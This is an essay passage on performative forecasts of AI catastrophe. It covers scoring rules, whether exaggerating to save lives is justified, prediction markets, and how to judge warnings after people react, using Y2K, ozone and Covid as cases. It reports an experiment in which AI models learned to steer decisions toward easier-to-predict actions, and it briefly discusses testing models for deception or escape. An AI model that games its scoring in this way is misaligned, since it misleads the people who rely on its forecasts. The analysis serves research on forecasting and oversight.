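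For the earlier bank with accurate forecasts of 2%, 16.7% and 90%, the set would contain only 2%, assuming that this is the chance of failure when nobody publishes anything. For a warning that reduces the danger, such as one with R(p) = 0.40 − 0.35p, the set must contain 40%, the risk without a forecast, and therefore also 26%, the risk after publishing 40%. The system can no longer choose the forecast, but readers get a less precise one. Heitzig also notes that a proper scoring rule for sets is hard to design.

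### Learning about the world and steering it

The machine-learning terms for the forecasts of 29.6% and 33.8% come from Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced them in 2020. A prediction is *performatively stable* if no other prediction would do better in the world it has produced. It is *performatively optimal* if no other prediction would do better when each is judged in the world it would itself produce. Under the Brier score, a single probability is stable exactly when it is self-consistent, so 29.6% is stable. The 33.8% forecast is optimal.

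Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stability to an echo chamber, because the data that follow a stable prediction never give a reason to change it. They also distinguish two ways to improve a prediction: *learning*, which means fitting the world as it is, and *steering*, which means moving the world to a state that is easier to predict.

Suppose a forecaster has published 29.6% and switches to 33.8%. If the true risk stayed at 29.6%, the switch would make the expected score worse by 0.0018. But the new forecast also lowers the true risk to 28.2%, which improves the expected score by 0.0047, so the forecaster gains overall only because the forecast changes the risk.

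Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that stable predictions can be far from optimal, and found conditions under which the optimal ones can be computed efficiently. The coin-tossing forecaster in Perdomo's earlier example is an extreme case, where the event's true probability is always one percentage point away from the forecast. The forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated, but they explain none of the variation in outcomes, since they are practically 50% whether or not the event happens. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast could do in this example. Someone who always published 0% would have an average squared error of 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time.

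Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer outcomes as well as predict them accurately. Oesterheld and colleagues disagree, at least for AI systems, which they think should ideally not consider influencing the world at all. Perdomo's example shows why they might worry. Always publishing 100% would also give an error of 0.01, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. If the event is a catastrophe, one of these forecasts makes it very unlikely and the other makes it almost certain, yet they get the same score. If forecasters are going to steer, someone has to tell them which outcome to prefer, and Perdomo notes that the scoring formula can include that preference.

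### Scoring conditional forecasts

Forecasters can manipulate conditional forecasts in a different way, because they are scored only on their forecast for the response that happens. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on one road hard to predict. The forecaster can send everyone to a more predictable road by announcing a terrible jam on the first one, and the false forecast will never be tested.

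Their numerical version applies easily to AI. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% with a treaty and 75% with an all-out race, and the government picks whichever option has the lower published risk. If a forecaster reports both risks honestly, the government chooses the treaty and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely puts the treaty's risk at 80%, the government chooses the race and the forecaster gets a better expected score of about 0.19. The false figure is never tested because there is no treaty, so the forecaster is scored only on the accurate 75% figure.

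Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule prevents this in general, except rules that give the same score whatever happens. In their proof, people choose a hard-to-predict response when the forecast is accurate and an easy-to-predict one when it isn't, so lying always earns a better score. Boeken and colleagues also offer two ways around the result.

The first is to pay forecasters according to how well things turn out, plus a small bonus for accuracy. In the treaty example, suppose the forecaster gets 1 if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is. Lying about the treaty lowers the expected payment from 0.50 to 0.25, so the forecaster has no financial reason to lie as long as the accuracy bonus is always below 0.25. To set the bonus, the government has to know roughly how much better the best option is than the next best. It also has to follow the forecast.

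The bonus gives the forecaster a reason to state the treaty's risk accurately. Without the bonus, a forecast of "60% with a treaty, 75% with a race" would pay as well as the truth, because both lead to the same treaty. But the bonus depends only on the forecast for the option the government chooses, so the forecaster can still exaggerate the risk of a race without losing anything.

The second way is to remove the unpredictability penalty and score only the inaccuracy, (p − R)². With R(p) = 0.40 − 0.35p, the best forecast is then 29.6% again. Nobody can observe R, but one can estimate the penalty from repeated outcomes. If a forecaster gives probability f to n similar events and a fraction h of them happen, the estimate is

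(h − f)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

This formula is right on average, even with small samples, but it needs at least two outcomes for each response that people might choose. It could work for monthly forecasts of minor AI incidents. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, n − 1 is zero and the formula is undefined.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) solves the problem another way, by having two or more forecasters compete. Each one's reward is their own score minus the average score of the others. Making the world easier to predict helps everyone equally, so nobody gains by it. In the treaty example, suppose one forecaster lies and says 80% for the treaty, while a rival honestly says 50%. If the government goes by the more favourable forecast for each option, it chooses the treaty, and the liar's expected score is 0.09 worse than the rival's.

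The same idea works for a single probability. Suppose two panels publish forecasts and people react to the average. If both forecast 29.6%, neither can gain by switching to 33.8%. Switching would lower the risk to 28.9%, which would reduce both panels' penalties for unpredictability equally, but the panel that switched would score about 0.0024 worse than the other.

Hudson proved that, when options and outcomes are treated symmetrically, only zero-sum scoring rules of this kind can ensure that the decision-maker identifies the best option and gets honest forecasts for it. He also tested the method on small AI models that predicted the results of eight possible actions. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the choice towards actions that were easier to predict, and their forecasts for the other actions got worse. Models trained to compete didn't do this, and competition also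 removed most of this behaviour from models that had already learned it.

The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. That is a strong assumption for AI catastrophe, because a laboratory's employees may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. Forecasters also have less incentive to be honest about options that nobody takes, although a rival could exploit a very inaccurate forecast. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can strengthen this incentive by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable options, but few governments would decide on a treaty this way.

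*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers replacing scores with a fixed salary and a penalty for forecasters if an audit shows that they misreported. Adding audits to an ordinary score doesn't fully remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose publishing a forecast pulls the true risk 35% of the way towards it, and the honest forecast is 30%. Forecasters then get the best expected Brier score by publishing 6.7%. An audit penalty five times as heavy as the Brier penalty for the same error raises their best choice to 28.7%, but no finite penalty raises it to 30%. With a fixed salary, only the audit affects forecasters' pay, so honesty is their best choice.

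Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true one, which would make audits of catastrophe forecasts difficult. Still, auditors could check whether a published number matched the forecaster's working notes and remarks to colleagues.

### Campaigners, companies and reputations

People who forecast AI catastrophe probably have other motives that matter far more than a few thousandths of a Brier point. Most who publish these forecasts will never receive a score for them, and many care a great deal about how readers react.

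A campaigner who wants precautions has a reason to overstate the risk. A company may understate it to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it because danger can make a product look powerful. It can also do both, by stressing the dangers of AI in general and the safety of its own models. So readers who know that a forecaster works for an AI company still can't tell which way to correct the number.

Reputation can distort forecasts more subtly. If the best score earns all the attention, forecasters have a reason to publish different numbers even when they believe the same thing. Suppose twenty equally good forecasters believe that a disaster has a 10% chance, and nineteen of them say so. If the twentieth publishes 9%, they will get the best score as long as the disaster doesn't happen, which they believe is 90% likely. If everyone reasons this way, the published numbers fall until someone publishes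 a very high one, hoping to be the only person who predicted the disaster.

Forecasters mostly face pressure to give low probabilities of human extinction. They may be ridiculed for years if they predict extinction and it doesn't happen, but nobody would be left to criticize them for wrongly dismissing it. Among people who already fear AI, though, giving a low number may hurt a forecaster's reputation.

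### Should forecasters exaggerate to save lives?

The argument for deliberate exaggeration is that it could save lives. With R(p) = 0.40 − 0.35p, publishing 60% instead of 29.6% would lower the true risk from 29.6% to 19%. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, that would save more than 80 million lives on average. Most people think it is acceptable to lie to save one life, so it may seem strange to let that many people die for the sake of an accurate percentage.

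A more modest argument for exaggerating is that readers don't always take a number at face value. In the election experiment described earlier, people shown an 87% chance of winning gave an average estimate of about 70%. If readers shrink a frightening number in the same way, an exaggerated forecast could leave them with a more accurate belief than an honest one. But readers differ, so a number that corrects one person's belief will mislead another. The forecaster could instead explain the honest number better, for instance by comparing it with familiar risks.

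The main practical objection is that readers learn to discount exaggerated forecasts. Suppose they come to expect forecasters to double their figures, and so halve whatever they read. Publishing 59% then has the effect that publishing 29.6% used to have, and the risk is back at 29.6%. Exaggerating no longer achieves anything, but forecasters can't easily stop, because readers would halve an honest number too. The self-consistent forecast is then 34.0%, so honest forecasting leaves the risk over four points higher than it did before anyone exaggerated.

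If readers decide that campaigners would publish 60% whatever the evidence, they learn nothing from the number and the risk stays at 40%. Compared with an honest warning, a successful exaggeration lowers the risk by 10.6 points, while an ignored warning leaves it 10.4 points higher. So if exaggerating made the public distrust one later warning of the same importance, almost all of the gain would be lost. Other forecasters would lose some trust too, since readers may not distinguish between them.

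This objection doesn't apply to someone who is certain that no later warning will matter. But AI forecasters usually make more than one forecast. Christiano gave a second forecast a week after his first, and the AI Futures Project regularly revises its dates. Exaggeration is also hard to hide in a field where people share drafts and talk to journalists. One leaked message giving a lower private estimate could discredit honest warnings along with the exaggerated one.

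Exaggeration can also do harm when people believe it. A government that believes the risk is 60% may spend money or restrict people's freedom in ways it would reject at 30%. It may also take money from work on other dangers whose advocates were honest. And as the dispute over *AI 2027* showed, frightened readers don't necessarily do what the forecaster hoped.

The ethical objection to exaggerating a forecast holds even if nobody finds out. If ministers would act at 40% but not at 30%, a forecaster who believes 30% but publishes 60% has secretly taken the decision away from them. Honest conditional forecasts remove much of the excuse for this, because the true risk of doing nothing may be alarming enough. A forecaster who still wants to exaggerate must believe that ministers who knew the true figures would make the wrong choice. That belief may be correct, but the forecaster can argue for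 it openly by publishing 30% and saying that this is an intolerable risk.

I think the case against exaggeration is much stronger for anyone who expects to be heard again. It is weakest for a well-informed person with one chance to prevent an imminent disaster, but even they would usually do better to reveal their evidence than to inflate a number.

### What markets and panels can cure

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that people often read the price as a probability because traders have a reason to buy if they think the event is more likely than the price implies, and to sell if they think it is less likely. The paper cites research in which markets were closer to the result than polls 74% of the time across five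 US presidential elections.

Markets reduce the temptation to steer events with a forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little influence on the price, the market settles close to a self-consistent forecast. A large panel can have the same effect. If a hundred experts each receive a Brier score for their own forecast and people react to the average, each expert has a hundredth of the influence of a lone forecaster. The gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth then shrinks from nearly six percentage points to less than a tenth of a point.

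Neither remedy helps much when forecasters care about something other than their score. A company facing billions of dollars in regulatory costs could afford to lose money pushing down the price in a small market, and a wealthy campaigner could push it up. Other traders would profit by correcting the price, but only if they had enough money and confidence. On a panel, publishing the median limits what one dishonest member can do, and keeping individual answers anonymous protects members' reputations. But neither measure helps if most members share a motive, for example because they work for AI companies or belong to the same movement.

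Markets also need someone to settle the contracts, and a catastrophe may leave no one to do it. This can push the price far below the actual risk even if traders are honest. If the risk is 30% but the market would survive to pay out in only half of the catastrophes, a contract that pays a dollar is worth at most about 15 cents. Delay lowers the price further. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in 2050 is worth about 31 cents today, so a contract on a 10% risk would sell for about 3 cents unless the market paid interest on the money.

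A market can't find an accurate price where none exists, either. In the example of a government that acts only on forecasts above 20%, the risk is 50% at any lower price and 5% at any higher one. Traders who understood this would buy at 19 cents and sell at 21, so the price would hover around 20 cents. Reading that price as a 20% risk would be wrong whether or not the government acted.

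## Judging a warning after people have acted on it

If people take precautions after a forecaster warns of a disaster, and the disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been wrong or the precautions may have prevented the disaster. A Brier score can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares the forecast only with the outcome.

Suppose a scientific body publishes a 30% risk of AI catastrophe, and governments respond by halving that risk. In 100 such worlds, 70 would have been safe without the warning, 15 are safe because of it, and 15 suffer a catastrophe anyway. So if no catastrophe happens, the chance that the warning prevented one is only 15 in 85, or 18%. The body's supporters will probably be wrong to say that it did, even though it halved the risk. Its critics will also be wrong if they conclude that there was never any danger.

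### When the outcome is evidence

Philosophers of science call such forecasts *reflexive predictions*. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) gives Roger Buck's 1963 definition. A prediction is reflexive if publicizing it changes whether it comes true, people needed to hear it to form the relevant beliefs, they act on those beliefs, and someone finds the result abnormal or unexpected. Buck thought such predictions posed no special problem for science.

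Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, called that consensus premature and attributed it to too narrow a definition. On Kopec's wider definition, a prediction is reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the event. The 30% warning is then reflexive in all 100 worlds, rather than only in the 15 where it prevented the catastrophe, as on Buck's definition.

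Harel objects that these definitions depend on what would have happened without publication, which nobody can observe. He suggests comparing how accurate a theory's predictions were before and after people came to believe it. Suppose an economist's theory predicts wheat prices correctly until the economist publishes it. Growers then read that prices will fall, so they plant less wheat and prices rise. The earlier successes make it plausible that the growers' reaction caused the failure. If the theory had also failed before publication, the economist couldn't blame the growers.

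The comparison can show that an excuse is bad, but it can't prove that one is good, because a drought might have raised the price in the same year. It also requires earlier predictions of the same quantity, and there has never been an AI catastrophe to predict. Asteroid predictions are easier to judge. In another of Harel's examples, a physicist correctly predicts that an asteroid will hit Earth unless someone finds a new way to stop it, and an engineer then invents one. Nobody would count the asteroid's miss against physics, because physics had a long record of success before the engineer intervened.

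An outcome is evidence for a theory only if, given how people acted, it was more likely under that theory than under the alternatives. Suppose a reader is undecided about whether a new kind of AI agent is dangerous or harmless. If nobody takes precautions, the chance that the agents cause a major attack within a year is 50% if they are dangerous and 1% if they are harmless.

- **Evidence against the warning.** Companies ignore the warning, release the agents, and no attack follows. The reader's probability that the agents are dangerous should fall from 50% to 34%.
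- **No evidence.** Governments ban the agents before release. There would be no attack under either theory, so the reader should stay at 50%.
- **Evidence for the warning.** Companies release the agents with a monitor that blocks and records any attempt to break into other computers. No attack succeeds, but the monitor records several attempts. If such a record had a 90% chance of appearing with dangerous agents and a 10% chance with harmless ones, the reader should rise to 90%.

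No catastrophe happens in any of the three years. A forecaster also deserves no credit for a prediction that comes true only because people believed it, as when laboratories skip safety tests because the forecaster said their rivals would.

### The millennium bug

The millennium bug, or Y2K, came from computer programs that stored years as two digits and might therefore read 2000 as 1900. People feared that power supplies, banks and air traffic control would fail at midnight on 1 January 2000. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, puts the worldwide cost of preparing at $300 billion to $500 billion. The date passed with little trouble.

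The economist John Quiggin had been calling the Y2K danger overstated since 1999. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on preparations was wasted, because those who had done little also came through unharmed. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. That autumn, the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that a US Senate panel was especially worried about China, Russia and Italy, and a British task force told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around New Year. Neither Italy nor Germany had a serious breakdown. Small businesses that had checked nothing reopened in January with few problems.

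But Italy had not ignored the warning. Goodwin, in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, traced a widely repeated figure of £1.6 million for Italian spending to the running costs of a single co-ordination office. Thomas cites estimates that in 1999 Italy spent $97 per telephone line and the United States $195, with telephone lines serving as a rough guide to the number of computers. Italy also got more for its money, because countries that started early had paid for the tools that cut repair costs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents, and had pressed suppliers to correct products sold everywhere. Quiggin answers that Australia should have waited too, which is reasonable advice for one country but would have failed if every country had followed it.

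Quiggin's other argument relies on evidence from before the deadline. During 1999, many accounting systems began processing dates that fell in 2000, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all failures to happen that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best forecast for 2000 was that no critical systems would fail. This is good evidence about organisations that had repaired nothing by then, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

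Engineers ran a more direct test by setting the clocks forward on systems that nobody had repaired. When a Swedish nuclear plant tried this in 1998, its computers shut down the reactor. At a Chrysler factory, the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. For those systems at least, the engineers saw what would have happened without repairs.

Testing also undermined the most frightening version of the warning, that chips embedded in lifts, aircraft and power stations would fail together. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), experts projected in late 1998 and early 1999 that 2% to 3% of these chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, the estimate, based on tests, had fallen to 0.001%.

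The committee still considered the $100 billion spent in the United States justified, because the danger had looked too serious in 1998 for a smaller effort. This reasoning supports the decision given what people knew at the time, but it doesn't show that the spending prevented $100 billion of damage.

The warning was therefore partly right. Important systems would have failed without repairs, and a few did fail. Thomas reports that a hospital computer program miscalculated women's ages after New Year, so more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. But a general collapse was never likely, and much of the checking of harmless equipment was probably wasted. Neither Thomas nor Quiggin is a neutral judge, since Thomas had run Deloitte's international Y2K services and Quiggin had publicly staked his reputation on a quiet New Year.

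### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production and later agreed to end it, and most of the ozone layer survived.

Researchers have simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, because the whole world shares one ozone layer and no country could serve as a comparison. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA modelled what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. In 2015 a team led by Martyn Chipperfield estimated that, without the treaty, the hole over Antarctica would have been 40% larger by 2013.

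Such a simulation is only as accurate as its model, and the early models of ozone loss were unreliable. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16% of ozone would eventually be lost. By 1984, its estimate had fallen to 2% to 4%. In 1985, British scientists announced the Antarctic hole, which none of the models had predicted.

But the treaty didn't stop scientists from checking the chemistry. In 1987, before any cuts took effect, a research aircraft flew into the hole and found ozone falling sharply where chlorine monoxide, a product of CFCs, was abundant. Because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, the models predicted a slow recovery. In 2016 a team led by Susan Solomon reported the first clear signs of one. The least certain part of the simulation is the 3% growth, which is a guess about what people would have done without the treaty. The United States had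 banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so some cuts would probably have happened anyway.

### Epidemic forecasts in 2020

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public changed anything. A lockdown began a week later, and by the end of June the United Kingdom had recorded about 40,000 deaths from the first wave. Critics who called the forecast wrong by a factor of twelve ignored its assumption that nothing would change. That assumption was also unrealistic, since people would have stayed at home once the hospitals filled up, whatever the government did.

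Places that reacted late provide a partial test of the forecast, which implied that about 0.8% of the British population would die. In Nembro, a town of about 11,500 people near Bergamo in Italy, the virus spread widely before anyone restricted movement, and more than 1% of residents died in March 2020 alone. An uncontrolled outbreak could therefore be as deadly as the team had assumed. But Nembro was one of the worst-hit towns in Italy, so it can't show how many people would have died across a whole country.

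Sweden never imposed a full lockdown. In April 2020, researchers using a model similar to Imperial's estimated that Sweden's existing policy would lead to about 96,000 deaths, but by the start of July the country had recorded roughly 5,500. Sweden kept that policy, so a policy change can't explain the error, though Swedes' voluntary caution explains part of it. Yet by July Sweden's death rate was about five times Denmark's and more than ten times Norway's, and both of those countries had locked down early. Sweden is therefore evidence that the model overestimated deaths and also that precautions saved lives.

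Researchers still dispute how many lives the restrictions saved. A team that included Ferguson estimated that they had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May. Critics led by Kristian Soltesz replied that the model's design led it to attribute most of the drop in transmission to lockdowns. The model assumed that the virus's spread changed only when governments acted, so it couldn't account for people becoming careful on their own.

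Very short-range forecasts mostly avoid the dispute over whether people's response to a warning changed the outcome. People who die of Covid-19 have usually been infected for two weeks or more, so a new rule can hardly change the number of deaths tomorrow. In the spring of 2020, the University of Washington published daily ranges that should have contained the next day's deaths in each US state 95% of the time. One evaluation found that the true number fell outside those ranges as much as 70% of the time, which people heeding the forecast could not have caused.

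### Testing a warning about AI

The best evidence in these cases came from things the warning couldn't have changed, such as an unrepaired computer, the chemistry of chlorine, or deaths from infections that had already happened. For AI, the nearest equivalent to setting the clock forward is to test a model in a sealed environment without its safeguards, because a law that requires monitoring doesn't change how an unmonitored model behaves. Years without a catastrophe count against the warning if increasingly capable models rarely try to deceive people or escape, but not if they often try and the safeguards stop them.

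The testers would need to choose the model carefully. Developers train their products to behave well partly because of past warnings, so a product's good behavior may be a result of those warnings rather than evidence that they were wrong. Testing versions from before that training would help. But no test of a single model can show how often an escape would end in catastrophe, because that also depends on how people would fight back.

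For minor incidents, investigators could compare developers who heeded a warning with those who didn't by counting the unauthorised actions per million tasks at each company. They would face the same difficulty as with Italy, since a careless company can copy safety methods that others developed. It may also have weaker models, which would make it look safer than it is. The comparison fails altogether for a global catastrophe, as it did with ozone.

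Forecasters can also publish a separate risk estimate in advance for each response they expect. Suppose one puts the risk by 2030 at 40% if nothing changes, 35% if companies sign voluntary agreements, and 15% if governments require independent tests before every release. If 2030 arrives with only voluntary agreements and no catastrophe, readers will know to judge the 35% figure, and the forecaster can't claim that the agreements removed nearly all of the danger. Without such a record, forecasters can credit almost any event with preventing a disaster, including the White House accord of September 2026. Even with the record, the figures for responses that nobody tried would still be untested.

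### How the AI forecasts have done so far

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first year of their own scenario with what happened. In February they estimated that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. The February figure was an average across categories of related predictions. Counting each prediction separately would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%.

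In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups of forecasters in October. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who read a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

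| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate in 2025 | $18 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
| Combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
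| Best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Problems in about 2054, but AI solved one of them in 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He estimates that overall progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he examined, although people had called it extreme.

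AI progress in 2025 fell short of the scenario in *AI 2027*, and this counts against the forecast. The scenario is very unlikely to have caused the shortfall by alarming people into slowing progress. The clearest miss was on a coding test that companies were competing to top, while their revenue ran ahead of the scenario and their computing power mostly kept pace with it.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up AI research 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. This doesn't contradict the grade of 75%, which is an average over many quantities. But the speed of AI research may matter more than the other quantities, because it drives them.

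The five-month lead is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, rather than twice. If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration across that range, AI alone could have sped up progress by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 2.5. Still, even Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, changed his forecast because of the finding. In August he had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

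### Good forecasts of technology and poor forecasts of politics

Cleo Nardo argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that the technical forecasts have held up better than the political ones. Nardo's main example is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which correctly described chatbots that would write notes to themselves and then become agents, and came close on the size of the largest training runs. It also predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological networks. Kokotajlo now says the propaganda was less severe than he feared, and the division didn't happen. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

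The sample is small, and both forecasts involve the same person. But the pattern has a plausible explanation, since forecasters can extend the fairly steady trends in AI capabilities and have no such trend to extend in politics. Forecasters also did well on some slow-moving questions. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

A self-consistent forecast depends on predicting how governments, companies and voters will react, and such predictions have gone badly. Nardo has the impression that the AI Futures Project treats the political response as determined outside its models. That is sensible for a conditional forecast of technology, but it means that the group's good record on technology is no evidence that it could calculate R.

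Correctly predicting AI capabilities also doesn't confirm a forecast of catastrophe. Two people could both have predicted the AI systems of 2026 perfectly and still disagree about whether such systems will stay under control or take over, so we can't tell from their success which of them is right about the danger.

The LEAP figures show roughly how much the record should matter. A reader who trusted the panel's medians for 2050 and was now certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate from 2% to 5%. Most of the disagreement about catastrophe would remain, because the sceptics and the concerned experts who argued in 2023 were more than a hundredfold apart. The sceptics' case is still somewhat weaker than it was, because it relied partly on the assumption that the world changes slowly.

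### Losing trust after a quiet year

People may stop listening to forecasters long before the evidence justifies it. R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, an opinion article by Marc Hyden, appeared less than two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It begins with the Mayan calendar, which supposedly set the end of the world for December 2012, and with a climate deadline attributed to Greta Thunberg. Those predictions rested on entirely different evidence, so we can infer almost nothing about AI from their failure. But readers who can't judge the evidence about AI may reasonably fall back on the poor record of doomsday predictions in general.

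The same thing happened with Y2K. In The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, Thomas describes how people came to believe the problem had been exaggerated, perhaps to guarantee programmers a large payday. He says people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings about climate change. He thinks this is completely the wrong conclusion, though he accepts that some suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell their services.

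People are partly right to distrust those who claim credit for a quiet outcome. Quiggin points out that nobody inside an organisation risked much by demanding a full Y2K repair, because a quiet New Year would look like success. Anyone who proposed waiting for faults to appear could expect the blame if something broke. Looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, Quiggin writes that everyone claimed victory at the time and hardly anyone has changed their mind since. Australia had spent A$12 billion on Y2K, but its government never seriously compared the costs with the benefits.

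We can calculate how much trust a forecaster should lose when a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen. Suppose one forecaster says each year that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a rival says 1%, and a reader trusts them equally. After one year without a catastrophe, the reader should give the first forecaster a 48% chance of being right. This should fall to 38% after five years and 13% after 20. The reader would be overreacting to dismiss the first forecaster after one year, but should clearly favor the rival after 20. If people have acted on the warnings, trust should fall more slowly, but only to the extent that their actions plausibly reduced the risk.

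### Fixing a date in advance

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, asks people who fear AI to stop and seriously reconsider in January 2028 if the situation still feels much as it did when the post appeared. Its author suspects that some of the fear comes from old emotional wounds, and that people will always find the danger to be just around the corner. The post also points out that if *AI 2027* turns out wrong, its defenders can say that the forecast went viral and changed the outcome. It asks readers to work out beforehand how that would look different from a mistaken forecast.

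Many commenters on *Consider chilling out in 2028* thought the date was too early. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a normal 2028 would hardly count against their view. Another expected the growth in computing power to slow by around 2030, and suggested 2032 or 2034 instead. The post raised the worry that if forecasters had chosen an early date to frighten people, they were crying wolf. A commenter agreed that many people would come away believing experts had confidently predicted very short timelines.

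"Feels much as it did" is too vague to settle an argument, and forecasters who expect different things need different test dates. January 2028 is now a good date for the AI Futures Project, whose members all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Suppose "likely" means a 70% chance, a sceptic puts the chance at 20%, and a reader gives the two views equal weight. If nobody slows down and no such system has arrived by January 2028, the reader's confidence in the group should fall from 50% to 27%. If one has arrived, it should rise to 78%. If developers slow down substantially, the forecast remains untested and the reader should stay at 50%.

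Sceptics should also be held to a date like this. Researchers who expected AI to solve its first Millennium Problem in about 2054 were wrong by about 28 years, because it solved one in 2026, and they can't say that a warning changed the result.
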